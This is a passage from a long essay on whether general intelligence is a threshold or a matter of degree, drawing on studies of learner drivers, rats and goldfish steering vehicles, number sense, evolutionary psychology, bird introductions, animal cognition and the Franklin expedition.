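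In Britain, learners take an average of about 45 hours of lessons and 22 hours of private practice before they pass the driving test, according to the government agency that runs it. They still have much to learn. Daniel Mayhew and colleagues reported in 2003 that the crash rate of new drivers in Nova Scotia fell by about 41 per cent over their first seven months of driving alone, which is too fast for ageing to explain much of the drop. James and Scott McKnight studied more than 2,000 crashes involving young American drivers and found that most involved failures to pay attention, to look in the right place or to adjust speed to the conditions. Relatively few involved extreme speed or deliberate risks. So after the test, drivers probably improve more in their judgement about the road than in their control of the car.

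Practice before the test helps with this as well. When Sweden lowered the age for supervised practice to 16, learners who started early practised for nearly 120 hours on average, compared with fewer than 50 before the change. Nils Petter Gregersen and colleagues estimated that their later crash risk was about 40 per cent lower. Some of that reduction may be due to the kind of family that spends so many hours practising.

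### Rats and goldfish at the controls

Steering a vehicle to a visible goal does not require a human brain. Crawford, Knouse and colleagues taught rats (17, according to the University of Richmond, 2019) to drive a small electric car, as they report in *Enriched environment exposure accelerates rodent driving skills* (2020). The car had an aluminium floor and three copper bars. According to Smithsonian Magazine, a rat completed an electrical circuit when it put its paws on a bar, and the car moved left, right or straight ahead, depending on the bar. The car stopped when the rat let go.

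Lambert (2025), in *Illuminating the Shadows of Neuroscience*, describes how her students trained the rats by standard methods. They rewarded the rats with pieces of sweet breakfast cereal for approaching the car, then for working the controls, and finally for driving to a goal. They lengthened the distances as the rats improved.

The experiment compared male rats from ordinary laboratory cages with others that had lived among toys, ladders and other objects. The second group learned to drive better and stayed interested in the car when the researchers stopped giving rewards. The university's announcement went further and said that the rats from ordinary cages failed their driving test. Since both groups were the same species, how well a rat learned to drive depended on its earlier experience as well as the brain it was born with.

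Rats can also control a vehicle without riding in it. In *Change in hippocampal theta oscillation associated with multiple lever presses*, researchers trained five rats to press the correct lever to bring a food-carrying robot towards them. The training took three to four weeks of daily sessions, most with more than 20 trials.

The goldfish had the stranger task of driving on land. Givon, Samina and colleagues (2022), in *From fish out of water to new insights on navigation mechanisms*, put six goldfish, one at a time, in a water tank on a wheeled platform. A camera above the tank tracked the fish. When the fish was near a side of the tank and facing outwards, a computer drove the platform in that direction. Otherwise, the platform stayed still. The arena measured three metres by four. Each time the fish made the platform touch a pink board on the wall, a researcher dropped a food pellet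 into the tank.

Each fish had 15 minutes to get used to the vehicle, followed by sessions of up to 30 minutes every other day. The paper shows the first routes of two fish, both of which wandered at random. Over the following sessions, the fish reached the target more often, took less time and travelled shorter distances. The increase in successes between the first and last sessions would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.002), although the study had only six fish.

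Further tests ruled out some simple explanations. Two fish started from new places and still reached the board by routes about as direct as before, so they had not just memorised a series of movements. When boards of other colours were added, the fish still went to the pink one. When the researchers moved the pink board to the opposite wall, a fish drove back to the old location and tried it several times from different angles before heading for the board. By the third trial it went straight to the new place. It had apparently learned where the food was as well as what the target looked like.

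The computer blocked any movement that would bring the vehicle within 20 centimetres of an obstacle, so the goldfish did not learn to avoid collisions. They could see the target from everywhere in the arena, and Givon and colleagues acknowledge that steering towards a visible landmark was enough to solve the main task. The controls also suited a fish, because one that simply tries to swim to the target will end up at the side of the tank nearest to it, facing outwards, which is the position that drives the vehicle there. The fish did have to cope with a delayed response and the way the tank distorted their view.

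Neither experiment included traffic, so the rats and goldfish did not have to predict what other drivers would do. They learned no rules of the road and drove only to places where they got food. People designed the vehicles and trained each animal to use them. The results support the degree view for two parts of driving that humans share with other animals, finding the way to a goal and learning what a new control does. They do not show whether the rest of driving takes more of the same ability or something that rats and goldfish lack.

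### A sense of number

Mathematics also has an older basis, though it seems much further from anything an animal does. Babies can tell larger collections from smaller ones long before they can count. In 2000 Fei Xu and Elizabeth Spelke found that six-month-olds could distinguish 8 dots from 16, but not 8 from 12. Monkeys, crows and some fish have similar abilities. Psychologists call this the approximate number sense, and its accuracy depends more on the ratio between two quantities than on their difference.

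A common model treats each impression of quantity as noisy. A collection of *n* objects produces an impression that varies around *n*, with a spread of *w* times *n*, where a smaller *w* means a sharper sense of number. The chance of correctly choosing the larger of two collections, *n₁* and *n₂*, is then

Φ( |*n₁* − *n₂*| / (*w*√(*n₁*² + *n₂*²)) ),

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the size of the difference relative to the noise into a probability. An adult with a *w* of 0.15 would be right about 80 per cent of the time with 10 dots against 12, and equally often with 100 against 120. With 100 against 102, the same adult would be right only about 54 per cent of the time, which is hardly better than guessing.

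To do arithmetic, people must reliably tell 100 from 102, and they need number words or written numerals to do so. Children learn the meanings of the first few number words slowly. A child who can recite the numbers to ten may be able to hand over one toy on request for months before managing two, and then take months more to manage three. At around four, most children realise that each word in the list means one more than the word before, and they can then apply this to every number they can recite. The chimpanzee Ai, whom Tetsuro Matsuzawa trained in Japan, learned to match numerals to collections of objects, but each new numeral took her about as long as the last.

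This is one of the better pieces of evidence for something like a threshold. The child progresses gradually until one discovery makes every further number easier to learn. But this threshold is within one subject, and the child reaches it using a list of words that other people supply.

### Old circuits, new uses

In 2007 the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed that people learn skills such as reading and arithmetic, which are too recent to have shaped the brain through evolution, by taking over and adapting brain circuits that evolved for a similar purpose. They called this process neuronal recycling. Reading uses areas that recognise objects, and arithmetic uses areas in the parietal lobe, towards the top and back of the brain, that deal with quantity and space.

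If the hypothesis is right, people from different cultures should use much the same parts of the brain for the same skill. The old function should leave traces in the new one, and a skill should be harder to learn the more it departs from what the circuit did before. In 2009, André Knops and colleagues tested the link between arithmetic and space by training a computer program to tell from brain activity whether a person was moving their eyes left or right. Without further training, the program could also tell addition from subtraction better than chance, and it classed additions with movements to the right.

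In a 2008 study, Dehaene and colleagues looked for traces of the old number sense among the Mundurukú, an Amazonian people whose language has few number words and many of whom have little or no schooling. They showed 33 Mundurukú adults and children a line with one dot at the left end and ten at the right. They then presented numbers in between as dots, tones or spoken words, and each person pointed to where the number belonged on the line.

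On an evenly spaced line from 1 to 10, the number 3 belongs 22 per cent of the way along. The Mundurukú tended to place numbers on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios and 3 comes almost in the middle. American adults spaced small numbers and number words evenly, but shifted towards a logarithmic scale when they had to judge large collections of dots or series of tones without counting. The researchers concluded that people everywhere start with a logarithmic sense of number and learn the evenly spaced line through education.

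The first half of that conclusion is in doubt. Rafael Núñez and colleagues gave a similar task to the Yupno of Papua New Guinea in 2012, and unschooled adults mostly put every number at one end of the line or the other. Placing numbers along a line at all may therefore be something people learn. Both studies support the second half, that people need teaching to space numbers evenly.

Marie Amalric and Dehaene (2016) scanned the brains of 15 professional mathematicians and 15 academics from other fields while they listened to statements, thought for four seconds and judged each one true, false or meaningless. Some statements were about algebra, analysis, geometry or topology, and others were about general knowledge, for comparison. When the mathematicians thought about mathematics, they used areas in the parietal, frontal and lower temporal parts of both hemispheres. These areas hardly overlapped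 with those for language, but they did overlap with areas that both groups used for simple numbers and sums.

That fits the recycling hypothesis, but the evidence has limits. A brain scan shows where there is activity but not what the neurons are computing, and each point in the image covers a very large number of them. The parietal and frontal areas are also active in many other demanding tasks. Amalric and Dehaene could partly answer this last objection, because general-knowledge statements of similar difficulty did not produce the same activity.

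The number sense also explains only a little about who does well at mathematics. Michael Schneider and colleagues combined the results of many studies in 2017 and found a correlation of about 0.24 between how accurately people compare collections of dots and how well they do at mathematics, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation. The number sense could still be essential, since an ability that everyone shares can be necessary without explaining differences between people. But the weak correlation suggests that students of mathematics mostly have to learn things the number sense doesn't provide.

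Negative numbers are a simple example. Nobody can see a collection of minus three objects, so students have to think of debts, or positions to the left of zero, and then learn rules that go beyond both pictures. As late as 1758 the English mathematician Francis Maseres wanted to keep negative solutions out of algebra. To understand calculus, a student also needs fractions, functions and limits, each of which depends on earlier ideas that were once just as strange. People learn abstract mathematics by extending their number sense a little, then repeatedly extending what they have just learned.

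### The price of learning

These skills differ far more in how long they take to learn than in how new they are to the species. A first-time caller could talk on the telephone after a few minutes of instruction and dial after a few practice calls. A British learner needs nearly 70 hours of lessons and practice to pass a driving test. A student who has 150 hours of mathematics lessons a year and starts calculus in the twelfth year of school has already had about 1,650 hours of lessons, not counting homework.

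Calculus is nevertheless a simpler computation than walking. In 1961 James Slagle wrote a program that solved 84 of 86 integration problems, most of them from first-year university exams, on a computer far less powerful than any modern telephone. Honda's engineers began work on a walking robot in 1986 and took ten years to produce one that carried its own computers and power supply, and that robot still walked slowly and carefully. Slagle's program could carry out the steps of integration that students find so hard, but it contained nothing about what integrals are useful for, so it did not do everything a student learns to do.

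Children have to practise walking. Karen Adolph and colleagues recorded toddlers at play in 2012 and counted an average of about 2,400 steps and 17 falls an hour. But almost all children learn to walk without lessons, while many adults never learn calculus even when they are taught it. Animal movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and calculus is too recent for evolution to have prepared us for it. A learner with no built-in leanings would presumably find calculus easier than walking.

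How efficiently people acquire a new skill therefore varies widely and depends heavily on how close the skill is to an old one, as we would expect from Dehaene and Cohen's hypothesis. People can still learn skills that are far from any older ability, but this takes years of work. Human learning is general but uneven, and a list of what people can learn doesn't show how much more work some skills take than others.

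### Did the designers do the work?

Another reason telephones and cars may be weak evidence of general intelligence is that people designed them for people. A telephone handset reaches from the ear to the mouth. Before AT&T introduced push-button telephones in 1963, its researchers tested more than a dozen key arrangements to find which ones people used quickly and accurately. Road engineers choose lane widths and sign sizes to suit human eyes and reaction times. If designers have removed everything that people can't handle, we should expect people to be able to use the result.

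*Humans Are Spiky (In an LLM World)*, an online essay, applies this argument to comparisons between people and large language models (LLMs). It argues that people look general because they were the only workers available for most of history, so jobs and tools were built around their abilities. Judging a language model by how well it fits into those jobs may therefore measure the fit more than the generality. In the discussion of the essay, one reader replied that some standards do not depend on how work is organised, such as building a power station that generates a gigawatt. People can do that without language models, which can't do it without human help. A defender of the essay granted some difference in generality, but expected it to look much smaller if people had spent thousands of years making tools for language models.

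The best evidence that fit matters comes from poorly designed machines. In 1947 the psychologists Paul Fitts and Richard Jones collected 460 accounts of mistakes that American military pilots had made with aircraft controls. In half of them, the pilot had operated the wrong control, for example by raising the wheels instead of the wing flaps after landing. The levers for engine power, propeller and fuel mixture stood side by side, and their order varied from one type of aircraft to another. The throttle was on the left in the B-25 bomber but in the middle in the C-47 transport. Transfer did harm here, as it had in Saint-Pierre, because a pilot who changed aircraft could reach for where the throttle had been in the old one and get a different lever.

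Fitts and Jones blamed the cockpits more than the pilots. Another psychologist, Alphonse Chapanis, had proposed a cheap remedy during the war, putting a small wheel on the landing-gear lever and a wedge on the flap lever so that pilots could tell them apart by touch. American aviation rules still require those shapes on large aircraft.

These reports came from trained and often experienced people, so practice alone did not make up for a bad design. But the pilots had learned to fly the aircraft, and they presumably chose the right lever most of the time. Fitts and Jones did not count the correct choices, and pilots who died from their mistakes could not report them. Their study is good evidence that a poor fit makes people unreliable, but much weaker evidence that people can learn only what fits them.

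People have mastered some very awkward machines. Ford sold about 15 million Model Ts, which had the throttle on a lever by the steering wheel. The left pedal changed gear, the middle one engaged reverse and the right one was the brake. In the 1890s the psychologist George Stratton wore a lens that turned his view upside down and swapped left with right. After eight days he could move about and use his hands fairly well, although nothing around him had been designed for someone who saw that way. A bad fit makes learning harder and mistakes more common, but it often doesn't prevent learning.

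Humans also design tools to fit themselves, whereas the rats and goldfish drove vehicles that humans had designed for them. Designing a telephone that people can use requires knowing about electricity, acoustics and the human hand, and noticing what users get wrong. The objection therefore shifts much of the achievement from users to designers, but the designers are human too. It does make an ordinary person's ability to use a complicated device weaker evidence that this person could have coped with the problem behind it.

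People have also made mathematics easier to learn and use. Indian mathematicians developed the numerals that most of the world now uses, in which a digit's value depends on its position. This makes long multiplication far easier than it is with Roman numerals. Teachers arrange the subject in an order that students can follow. Mathematicians also choose problems that they have some hope of solving, and the problems that everyone gives up on produce no proofs. The mathematics that people know is therefore a sample biased towards what human minds can do.

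But people can adapt only the notation and the choice of problems to suit themselves, not the answers. 91 is 7 times 13, so it can't be prime, even if students would find that easier. Mathematicians have often had to accept results that contradict their intuitions, for example that there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, since each whole number can be paired with its double.

Astronomy provides a stricter test, because planets, unlike telephones and cars, were not designed for people to use. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus where an unknown planet should be, and Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position on the first night he looked. Le Verrier later applied the same method to Mercury's orbit and wrongly predicted another planet, Vulcan. Albert Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with a new theory of gravity,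 which used a geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann had begun to develop in the 1850s. People had to go well beyond their number sense and their everyday idea of space to reach that explanation.

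## Did humans evolve an ability to deal with the new?

People can learn about curved space with the brain they inherited, though none of our ancestors had more children because they understood it. This is puzzling because natural selection works slowly, on problems that keep coming back. A gene that gives its carriers 1 per cent more surviving children takes roughly 2,000 generations, or about 50,000 years for humans, to spread through a population of 10,000. A fire or flood that strikes a group once can't favour a gene for anywhere near that long.

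Cosmides and Tooby (2002) describe a puzzle in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*. A brain, like any computing system, applies rules, and it has to recognise a situation as one of a kind before it can choose a rule. Selection can build in rules only for kinds of situation that recurred across a species' range for many generations. It is therefore hard to see how a brain could produce behaviour that suits one particular situation, yet people do this constantly. For example, !Kung San hunters in southern Africa tip their arrows with poison from the larvae of one local beetle. This skill can't be an instinct, because many humans don't hunt, use arrows or live near such a beetle.

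Cosmides and Tooby, who helped found evolutionary psychology, distinguish two kinds of intelligence. *Dedicated intelligence* solves a fixed set of problems, and *improvisational intelligence* works out solutions to problems that are new to the species. Human colour vision is an example of the dedicated kind. It corrects for the changing colour of daylight, which every ancestor experienced, but it can't correct for the light of a sodium street lamp.

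A completely general problem-solver would struggle because the number of possible plans multiplies with each added step. If ten actions are possible at every step, there are a million plans with six steps and ten million with seven. Cosmides and Tooby call this combinatorial explosion, and they think it explains why only one lineage in four billion years has evolved improvisational intelligence.

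### Familiar parts in new combinations

Their own answer starts from many specialised abilities, such as recognising faces, learning a language and finding one's way. Each covers a narrow range, but every added ability widens the range of the whole. A mind with many of them can also look at one thing in several ways, for example by treating a man as a physical object, an animal, a son or someone with beliefs. Although these categories are old, the combination that fits a particular situation may be new. Even 20 categories, taken three at a time, give 1,140 combinations.

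A mind that can deal with new situations also has to keep track of where a fact applies. Knowing that the mushrooms here are edible is useful, but someone who relied on that three miles away might die. Cosmides and Tooby propose that people have a *scope syntax*, a set of mechanisms that mark information as true only here, only now or only in someone's opinion. The same mechanisms would also let people imagine events without later mistaking them for real ones. For example, a parent can picture a knife at the edge of the counter and work out that the baby would reach for it.

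People's behavior during eruptions fits this account quite well. The household at Stabiae combined two familiar things, falling stones and soft pillows. The commission at Saint-Pierre made a mistake of scope, applying what it knew to a situation where it didn't hold. Cosmides and Tooby also expect improvisation to stall when the elements are new. Mathematics fits the account less well, because students slowly become comfortable with new elements such as negative numbers and limits.

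Cosmides and Tooby admit that nobody has a full account of how improvisational intelligence could evolve, and their own is more of a sketch than a mechanism. Keeping track of scope may not be uniquely human. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let scrub jays hide worms and peanuts. Four hours later the birds mostly went for the worms, which they prefer. After five days, birds that had learned that worms rot went for the peanuts. These birds acted on their memory of where the worms were only when the worms would still be fresh.

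### An adaptation to rare emergencies

The psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa objected that Cosmides and Tooby never explain how specialised abilities combine into a general one. In *General Intelligence as a Domain-Specific Adaptation* (2004), he proposed that general intelligence is itself a specialised ability, for dealing with novelty. On this account, life on the African savanna hardly changed from one generation to the next, and instincts could handle nearly all of it. Occasionally people faced something for which they had no instinct, such as a brush fire started by lightning near the camp, a drought that wiped out the usual foods, or a flood that cut someone off from the group. People who could solve such problems by reasoning survived more often. Their ability became important everywhere only when humans filled the world with new things such as books, cars and telephones.

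Kanazawa predicted from this that intelligent people would be better at problems that are new to the species, but no better at problems our ancestors faced regularly.

One test uses a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to check the rule that a card with an A has a 3 on the back? The answer is A and 7, because an A behind the 7 would break the rule. Only 10 to 20 per cent of people get this right, but most succeed when a puzzle with the same logic is about a familiar social rule, such as who may drink alcohol.

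Keith Stanovich and Richard West compared the college admission scores of students who did and did not solve such puzzles. On the abstract version, those who succeeded had scored 83 points higher on average. On versions about social rules, the gap was 36 points in one test and 9 in another. Kanazawa also cites an experiment in which Irwin Silverman and colleagues led 106 people along a winding route through a wood and asked them to point to where they had started. Their performance was almost unrelated to their scores on a reasoning test (a correlation of −0.08).

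The rest of Kanazawa's evidence is weaker. In a large American survey, people who did better on a ten-word vocabulary test had spent more years in school (a correlation of 0.53), but they were no more likely to have married and had slightly fewer children. As Kanazawa acknowledges, intelligent people may not want to marry or have children. He also used the theory to explain reported differences in average IQ between countries. Other psychologists have criticised those figures because many come from small or unrepresentative samples. According to *On a dubious theory of cross-country differences in intelligence*, a later version of the argument measured novelty partly by distance, which it calculated as if the earth were flat.

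Results from a larger set of Wason puzzles contradict the second prediction. In Scientific American's *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?*, the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman describes a 2011 study in which he and three colleagues gave people 70 of them. Some had arbitrary rules, such as that diet soda must be in a purple container. Others concerned physical danger or fair exchange, which our ancestors knew well. People solved more of the familiar kinds, as evolutionary psychologists would expect, but those with higher general ability were more accurate on all three kinds. Specialised abilities may therefore make some problems easier for everyone, while a more general ability still helps.

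### Is *g* the right thing to explain?

Kanazawa's theory also faces a logical objection. He treats the general factor, *g*, as a mechanism inside each person. Borsboom and Dolan (2006), in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation*, reply that *g* describes differences between people, and so can't be a mechanism that everyone has.

They compare *g* to birth weight. Differences in birth weight may cause differences in health, athletic ability and survival. If nobody could weigh babies, a statistician might still infer a common factor from those effects. But birth weight, unlike a heart, is not an organ that does anything inside the body. Some hearts work better than others, but a doctor can discover that people have hearts by examining one person. Nobody could discover *g* that way, because it exists only in comparisons between people.

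Kanazawa answered in 2010 that all humans walk on two legs but run at different speeds, so individual differences can measure a universal adaptation. In *Evolutionary psychology and intelligence research cannot be integrated* (2011), Penke, Borsboom and colleagues rejected the comparison and repeated that *g* is a variable. Running speed also depends on lungs, training and age, so even a perfect ranking of runners would not identify the adaptation that makes running possible.

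This objection weakens Kanazawa's evidence more than the general idea. Correlations between test scores and life outcomes can't show what evolved in every human brain. People might still have an evolved ability to solve unfamiliar problems, whatever its relation to *g*, but researchers would have to look for it by studying how individual minds work.

### Fixed goals and open means

Chiappe and MacDonald (2003) argue in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning* that humans evolved general mechanisms for solving new problems. They accept that a mind without any built-in direction would face too many possibilities, but argue that motives prevent this. Hunger gives a child a problem to solve and a signal of success, but it doesn't specify the method. The child can cry, copy someone else, stumble on something that works or make a plan. Because the goal is fixed,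 the mechanisms for reaching it can be very general. Such mechanisms often fail, but they can still be worth having when no instinct applies.

Chiappe and MacDonald also disagree with Kanazawa about the past. They describe the Pleistocene, the period of repeated ice ages in which humans evolved, as a time of rapid and irregular change, when forest turned to cold steppe and back again, sometimes within decades. Climate records from high latitudes support this description. In tropical Africa, where our species evolved, temperatures changed less, though rainfall varied a great deal.

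The general mechanisms they mean are mostly parts of working memory, which holds information in mind while a person uses it. These parts keep a goal active, direct attention and suppress distracting impulses. One study they cite found correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 between working memory and reasoning, but it also compared different people, so it has the limits that Borsboom and Dolan describe. Brain injuries are better evidence. John Duncan and colleagues found that patients with frontal lobe damage scored 20 to 60 points lower on a test of unfamiliar reasoning problems than healthy people with the same level of acquired knowledge. Some patients understood an instruction but did not act on it. These findings suggest that something inside a person helps with many kinds of new problem.

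Chiappe and MacDonald see human intelligence as an elaboration of abilities that other animals have. Bernd Heinrich hung meat on a long string from a perch for ravens to retrieve. A successful raven reached down, pulled up a loop of string, stood on it and repeated this until it got the meat. Each movement may be innate, but the sequence was new. Some ravens managed it so quickly that Heinrich credited them with insight. A 2010 study of New Caledonian crows gives some reason for doubt. Alex Taylor and colleagues gave the crows a similar task but restricted their view of the food, and the birds did much worse. Seeing the food come closer may reward each pull, in which case a bird does not need to foresee the whole solution.

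### What recurs inside a new problem

Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, argues that neither theory solves the original puzzle. Kanazawa says new problems must have happened "frequently enough" for selection to act, and Chiappe and MacDonald say an adaptation must help with "sufficient frequency". Koenigshofer replies that something frequent is not new, and that if selection acted at all, something must have recurred.

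His answer is that abstract relations recurred. He writes a problem as *E* = *I* + *n*, where *I* is the relations that stay the same and *n* is the details that are new each time. Over many generations, the details differ too much for selection to act on them, but the relations remain. The relations he names are causation, similarity and covariation, which is the tendency of some events to occur together. In Kanazawa's example, lightning starts a fire by striking a tree it has never struck before. But fire still destroys what is in its path, this fire resembles earlier ones, and water or earth puts it out. A person born ready to look for such relations can deal with new problems such as a fire, a flood or a telephone.

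The immune system suggests that a mechanism for dealing with new things can evolve if those things have something in common. Vertebrates regularly survive germs that none of their ancestors met. Their immune cells shuffle a limited set of gene segments to make a huge variety of receptors, and the cells whose receptors happen to fit a germ multiply. New germs differ, but they all carry molecules that the body does not make.

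Koenigshofer is right that selection needs something that recurs, but this doesn't refute his opponents as completely as he thinks. Problems that no instinct solves can themselves be a recurring kind of problem, if holding a goal in mind and trying different means usually helps. Noticing causes and similarities may also help. These proposals could easily describe different parts of the same mind.

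None of the four answers requires a sharp threshold. Adding specialised abilities one at a time would gradually widen the range of problems a mind can handle. Kanazawa expects other species to have general intelligence to the extent that they faced new problems as they evolved, and Koenigshofer says that many species have it. Cosmides and Tooby come closest to proposing a threshold because they think improvisational intelligence evolved only once, but they describe it as a collection of many adaptations.

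### Birds in new countries

If the ability to deal with novelty comes in degrees, some species should cope better than others when people move them somewhere new. People have released birds around the world and often recorded what happened. Sol, Duncan and colleagues (2005), in *Big brains, enhanced cognition and response of birds to novel environment*, used records of more than 600 introductions. Species with larger brains for their body weight tended to establish themselves more often. The team also found evidence that these species succeeded because they more readily invented new ways of feeding.

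The number of birds released also matters. Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues (2020), in *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations*, found that populations with more founders were much more likely to survive. A small flock can die out through bad luck, however clever its members are. People also did not choose species or numbers at random, so researchers must separate the effect of brain size from the effect of how many birds people released.

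The pattern extends beyond birds. *Smart Moves* (2011) reports that amphibians and reptiles with relatively large brains also established themselves more often in six of seven regions of the world. In Australasia, smaller-brained species did better, perhaps because food was scarce and brains use a lot of energy.

Within groups of similar birds, the pattern can disappear. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* (2023) found no sign that larger-brained parrots were more likely to breed in the wild in the United States (p = 0.341). Only the time since a species first arrived made a clear difference. *How to behave when marooned*, a review of behaviour on islands, lists a finding that brain size did not predict which of 40 species of crows and ravens could colonise islands. Parrots and crows all have large brains for birds, so differences among them may be too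 small to matter. Alternatively, the broad pattern may reflect something other than brain size that differs between groups of birds.

Brain size is at best a rough measure of what a bird can do. In *Technical innovations drive the relationship between innovativeness and residual brain size*, Overington, Morand-Ferron and colleagues (2009) found that the link between innovativeness and brain size depends mainly on new feeding techniques. Trying an unfamiliar berry is a way of dealing with novelty, but it takes less capability than working out how to open a new kind of container.

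It is less clear whether unpredictable conditions caused large brains to evolve. *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds* (Sayol, Maspons and colleagues, 2016) compared more than 1,200 species and found larger brains where conditions varied more. Its reconstruction of the birds' history is consistent with brains evolving to be larger after species moved into more seasonal regions, but the brains may have been large already. A study by Trevor Fristoe, Carlos Botero and a colleague, reported by Birding Wire, found that large brains helped birds to colonise variable places but had often evolved in stable ones. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* (2019) reports that many small-brained birds, such as grouse, also live in harsh, variable places, so a large brain is not the only way to live with change.

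If Fristoe and Botero are right, birds' ability to cope with new situations may often be a side effect of brains that evolved for other reasons. That would count against the idea that novelty itself drove brain evolution, at least in birds. It would fit better with Cosmides and Tooby's view that a broad ability can come from many narrower ones.

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) doubts that general intelligence helps a species to last at all. Horseshoe crabs, which lack it, have existed for more than 450 million years, while our species has existed for only about 300,000. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest. These figures are a reminder that natural selection is not directed towards intelligence. But the comparison is between a whole group of horseshoe crab species and a single species of ape, and selection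 favours traits that help individuals to reproduce, whether or not their species lasts.

### General intelligence in other animals

Researchers have also looked for degrees of general intelligence by giving animals a set of different tests. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues tested 56 mice on five learning tasks, including a maze and a smell test. Mice that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for 38 per cent of the variation. Chiappe and MacDonald describe a similar result in rats, where a single factor accounted for 34 per cent.

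Results for chimpanzees conflict. In 2010, Esther Herrmann and colleagues found no general factor among more than 100 chimpanzees. But in 2014, William Hopkins and colleagues found one among 99, and estimated that genes accounted for about half of the differences between individuals.

Judith Burkart and colleagues reviewed this research in 2017. They concluded that the results from rodents and primates were consistent with general intelligence, but that researchers still had to show that the common factor measures reasoning rather than, say, how calm or motivated an animal is. In a reply in the same journal, Franck Ramus objected that a general factor needs no evolutionary explanation of its own. If selection improved several abilities for separate reasons, and animals use them together, a common factor can emerge.

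The factor may also be weaker than the early studies suggested. In 2020 Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues combined 555 correlations between different tests of animal cognition and found an average of about 0.19. A correlation of that size means that animals' results on one test account for less than 4 per cent of the variation in their results on another.

These differences are all within a species, so they have the same limit as *g* in humans. Comparisons between species are more relevant. In 2011 Simon Reader and colleagues collected published reports of innovation, tool use, learning from others and similar behaviour in 62 primate species, and allowed for how much scientists had studied each one. Species that scored high on one measure tended to score high on the others, and a single factor accounted for more than 65 per cent of the variation. High scores seem to have evolved separately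 in capuchins, baboons, macaques and great apes. If this factor reflects something like generality, other primates have it to different degrees, and it evolved more than once.

### The gap between humans and chimpanzees

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that the difference between humans and chimpanzees is much better evidence for general intelligence than IQ tests. Humans are better than chimpanzees at surgery, engineering, mathematics and thousands of other things. Selection can't have improved each of these separately, because nobody did most of them until recently. The simplest explanation is that these activities rely on some of the same mental work, and that humans became better at it.

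This is a good argument that human abilities have something in common, and it avoids the confusion between *g* and generality. It is weaker evidence on whether humans crossed a threshold, because it rests on a single comparison between two species that also differ in language, hands and length of childhood. It also compares a chimpanzee with people who have inherited thousands of years of discoveries, and on some tests of physical reasoning, young children do no better than chimpanzees.

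The gap between humans and chimpanzees looks wide partly because the species in between are extinct. A chimpanzee's brain is about 400 cubic centimetres and a modern human's about 1,350. *Australopithecus afarensis*, which lived more than three million years ago, had a brain of about 450, and the later *Homo erectus* averaged about 900. If these species were still alive, people might see a series instead of a gap. In 2009, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, roughly what they would expect in a primate brain of that size, so by that measure it is an enlarged primate brain rather than a new kind of organ.

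Human behaviour changed less evenly than brain size. *Homo erectus* and later humans made much the same kind of stone handaxe for over a million years. Farming, cities and spacecraft appeared within the last 12,000 years or so, long after brains had reached their present size. This later change looks much more like a jump, but it came too late for brain growth to explain it.

Some researchers think the jump was in the mind itself. In 2008 Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued that many animals notice when two things look alike, but only humans reason about relations between relations. In a simple test of this, an animal sees two identical shapes and has to choose another identical pair over a mismatched one. The new pair contains different shapes, so only the relation is the same. Some baboons learned this after many thousands of trials. In 2015 Anna Smirnova and colleagues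 reported that two hooded crows did it with no training on relations, after learning to match individual items. So the simplest form of this ability is not unique to humans. No animal has come close to what a student does with it in algebra, though, and the crow study doesn't show whether the student has more of the same ability or a different one.

The fossils and the results from birds and primates support the view that general intelligence is a matter of degree. The human record of invention is the best evidence for a jump, but a gradual change could also have produced it. Once people could learn from each other faster than they forgot, each generation could build on what the last one knew, even if no individual was much cleverer than before.

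## How much of the coping is done by one person, and how much by a culture?

As far as anyone can tell from skulls, people 50,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today. They had no cars, telephones or calculus, but a child born then and raised now would probably learn to drive and do algebra like anyone else. So the apparent generality of one mind may come largely from *cumulative culture*, the knowledge and technique that people have improved over generations beyond what one person could invent.

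Boyd, Richerson and Henrich argue in *The cultural niche* (2011) that learning from one another is how humans, a tropical ape, came to live almost everywhere on land. They think that the average human is probably cleverer than the average chimpanzee, but that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one of these places.

Their main example is a winter on King William Island in Arctic Canada, where monthly temperatures average between −25°C and −35°C. Inuit there made clothes from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They sewed waterproof boots with needles that made holes narrower than the thread. With no trees for firewood, they burned seal fat in stone lamps. They also lacked springy wood, so they made short bows from driftwood or antler and lashed a web of sinew along the side that stretches. A newcomer would need most of these skills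 before the first winter was over.

### The lost explorers

In 1845 Sir John Franklin took two ships to look for the Northwest Passage, the sea route around the north of Canada, and ice trapped them at King William Island. His crews had a large library, food for three years and two winters to learn how to live there. All 129 men died, mainly from starvation and scurvy, as Boyd writes in *Culture*, an essay for the Leakey Foundation. Inuit had raised children in the region for at least 700 years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903. He sought out the local Netsilik Inuit, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his whole crew survived.

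Comparing Amundsen with Franklin is not quite fair, because Amundsen had six companions, while Franklin's officers had more than a hundred men to feed, many of them ill. John Rae, a surgeon who had learned from Inuit and Cree hunters, lived off the land in the winter of 1846, several hundred kilometres from Franklin's ships, but he had only about a dozen people to feed. Even expert hunters might have failed to feed Franklin's crews. The crews' deaths are good evidence that intelligent people can't quickly invent Arctic skills, but weaker evidence that those skills would have saved them all.

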